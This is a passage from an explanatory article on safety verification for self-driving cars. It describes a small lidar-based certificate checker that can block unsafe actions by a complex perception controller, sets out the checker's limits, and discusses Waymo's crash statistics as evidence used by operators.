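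### Putting the guarantee in a simpler checker

Another option is to leave the network unverified and add a small program that can block dangerous actions. Borg and colleagues recommended such "safety cages" in 2018. But a safety cage must also detect what is on the road, and if it uses a neural network to do so, it is as hard to verify as the original system.

A simple checker that counts nearby lidar points works badly in snow. If the car brakes only when at least 10% of the points are close, it may hit a motorcycle that accounts for fewer than 10%. If the threshold is much lower, snowflakes can make the car brake on an empty road.

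Jackson and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The main controller, which can be as complicated as necessary, has to provide evidence that its next action is safe. For driving straight ahead, the process works as follows:

1. The controller filters out points that it believes are snow, then selects lidar points that cover the lane ahead. The lidar signs its data digitally, so the controller can't invent points.
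2. The checker confirms that every selected point is at least one stopping distance away.
3. It confirms that the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane's cross-section, with no gap larger than a set limit.
4. If any check fails, the checker blocks the action and the car takes a safer one, such as braking.

Each lidar point shows that nothing blocked the straight line between the sensor and that point. An obstacle wider and taller than the largest gaps would have blocked at least one of these lines. If the points pass the checks, no such obstacle is within the stopping distance. This conclusion holds even if the controller mistook a real object for snow, because removing that object's points would leave a gap.

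The researchers call this package of evidence a certificate. Unlike a robustness certificate, it concerns one action at one moment and does not prove any property of a network. Their checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. They proved by hand that the code performs the checks correctly, and used an automated solver to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

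They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow. The checker let the car continue when there was enough space ahead. The researchers then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded points from plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The checker found the resulting gaps and stopped the car from driving on.

The guarantee is limited because the checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, thin pole can fit between the lidar points. The vertical gaps between points also grow with distance. If the lidar's rows are 2° apart, the gaps are 0.7 metres at a distance of 20 metres and 1.7 metres at 50 metres, so a person lying on the road could fit between two rows. The checker also processes each moment separately and doesn't predict whether someone will step into the lane.

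For large obstacles already in the lane, this design makes the safety case much simpler. The argument depends on the lidar, the brakes and 32 lines of code, and the perception network can fail without causing a collision. A network error may instead make the car stop for no reason, which can be dangerous on a fast road. Robustness certificates could still be useful in such a car, mainly to reduce unnecessary stops.

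### What operators rely on

The public evidence about cars already in service is mostly statistical. The British consultation paper summarises research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists or motorcyclists than human drivers would have had. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

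None of these figures depends on a certificate for a neural network. Ghalan and colleagues describe operators' safety cases as evidence from repeated testing and fixing, much of it in simulation. Robustness proofs therefore seem to play little part in the public safety case for today's fleets.

Crash statistics have a major advantage over certificates because they measure the outcome that matters and include every part of the vehicle. But at the rate Jackson and colleagues use, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 56.7 million miles, so this evidence can't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The British government also notes that the results come from one operator in another country and may not apply to others.

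These statistics are available only after a fleet has driven millions of miles. Before a first launch or a major software update, a developer has to rely on other evidence. In the pedestrian example, the developer could run the verifier on a retrained network with the same 3,000 recordings before release. It would need to keep those recordings out of the training data and replace them if engineers started adjusting the network to pass the check.
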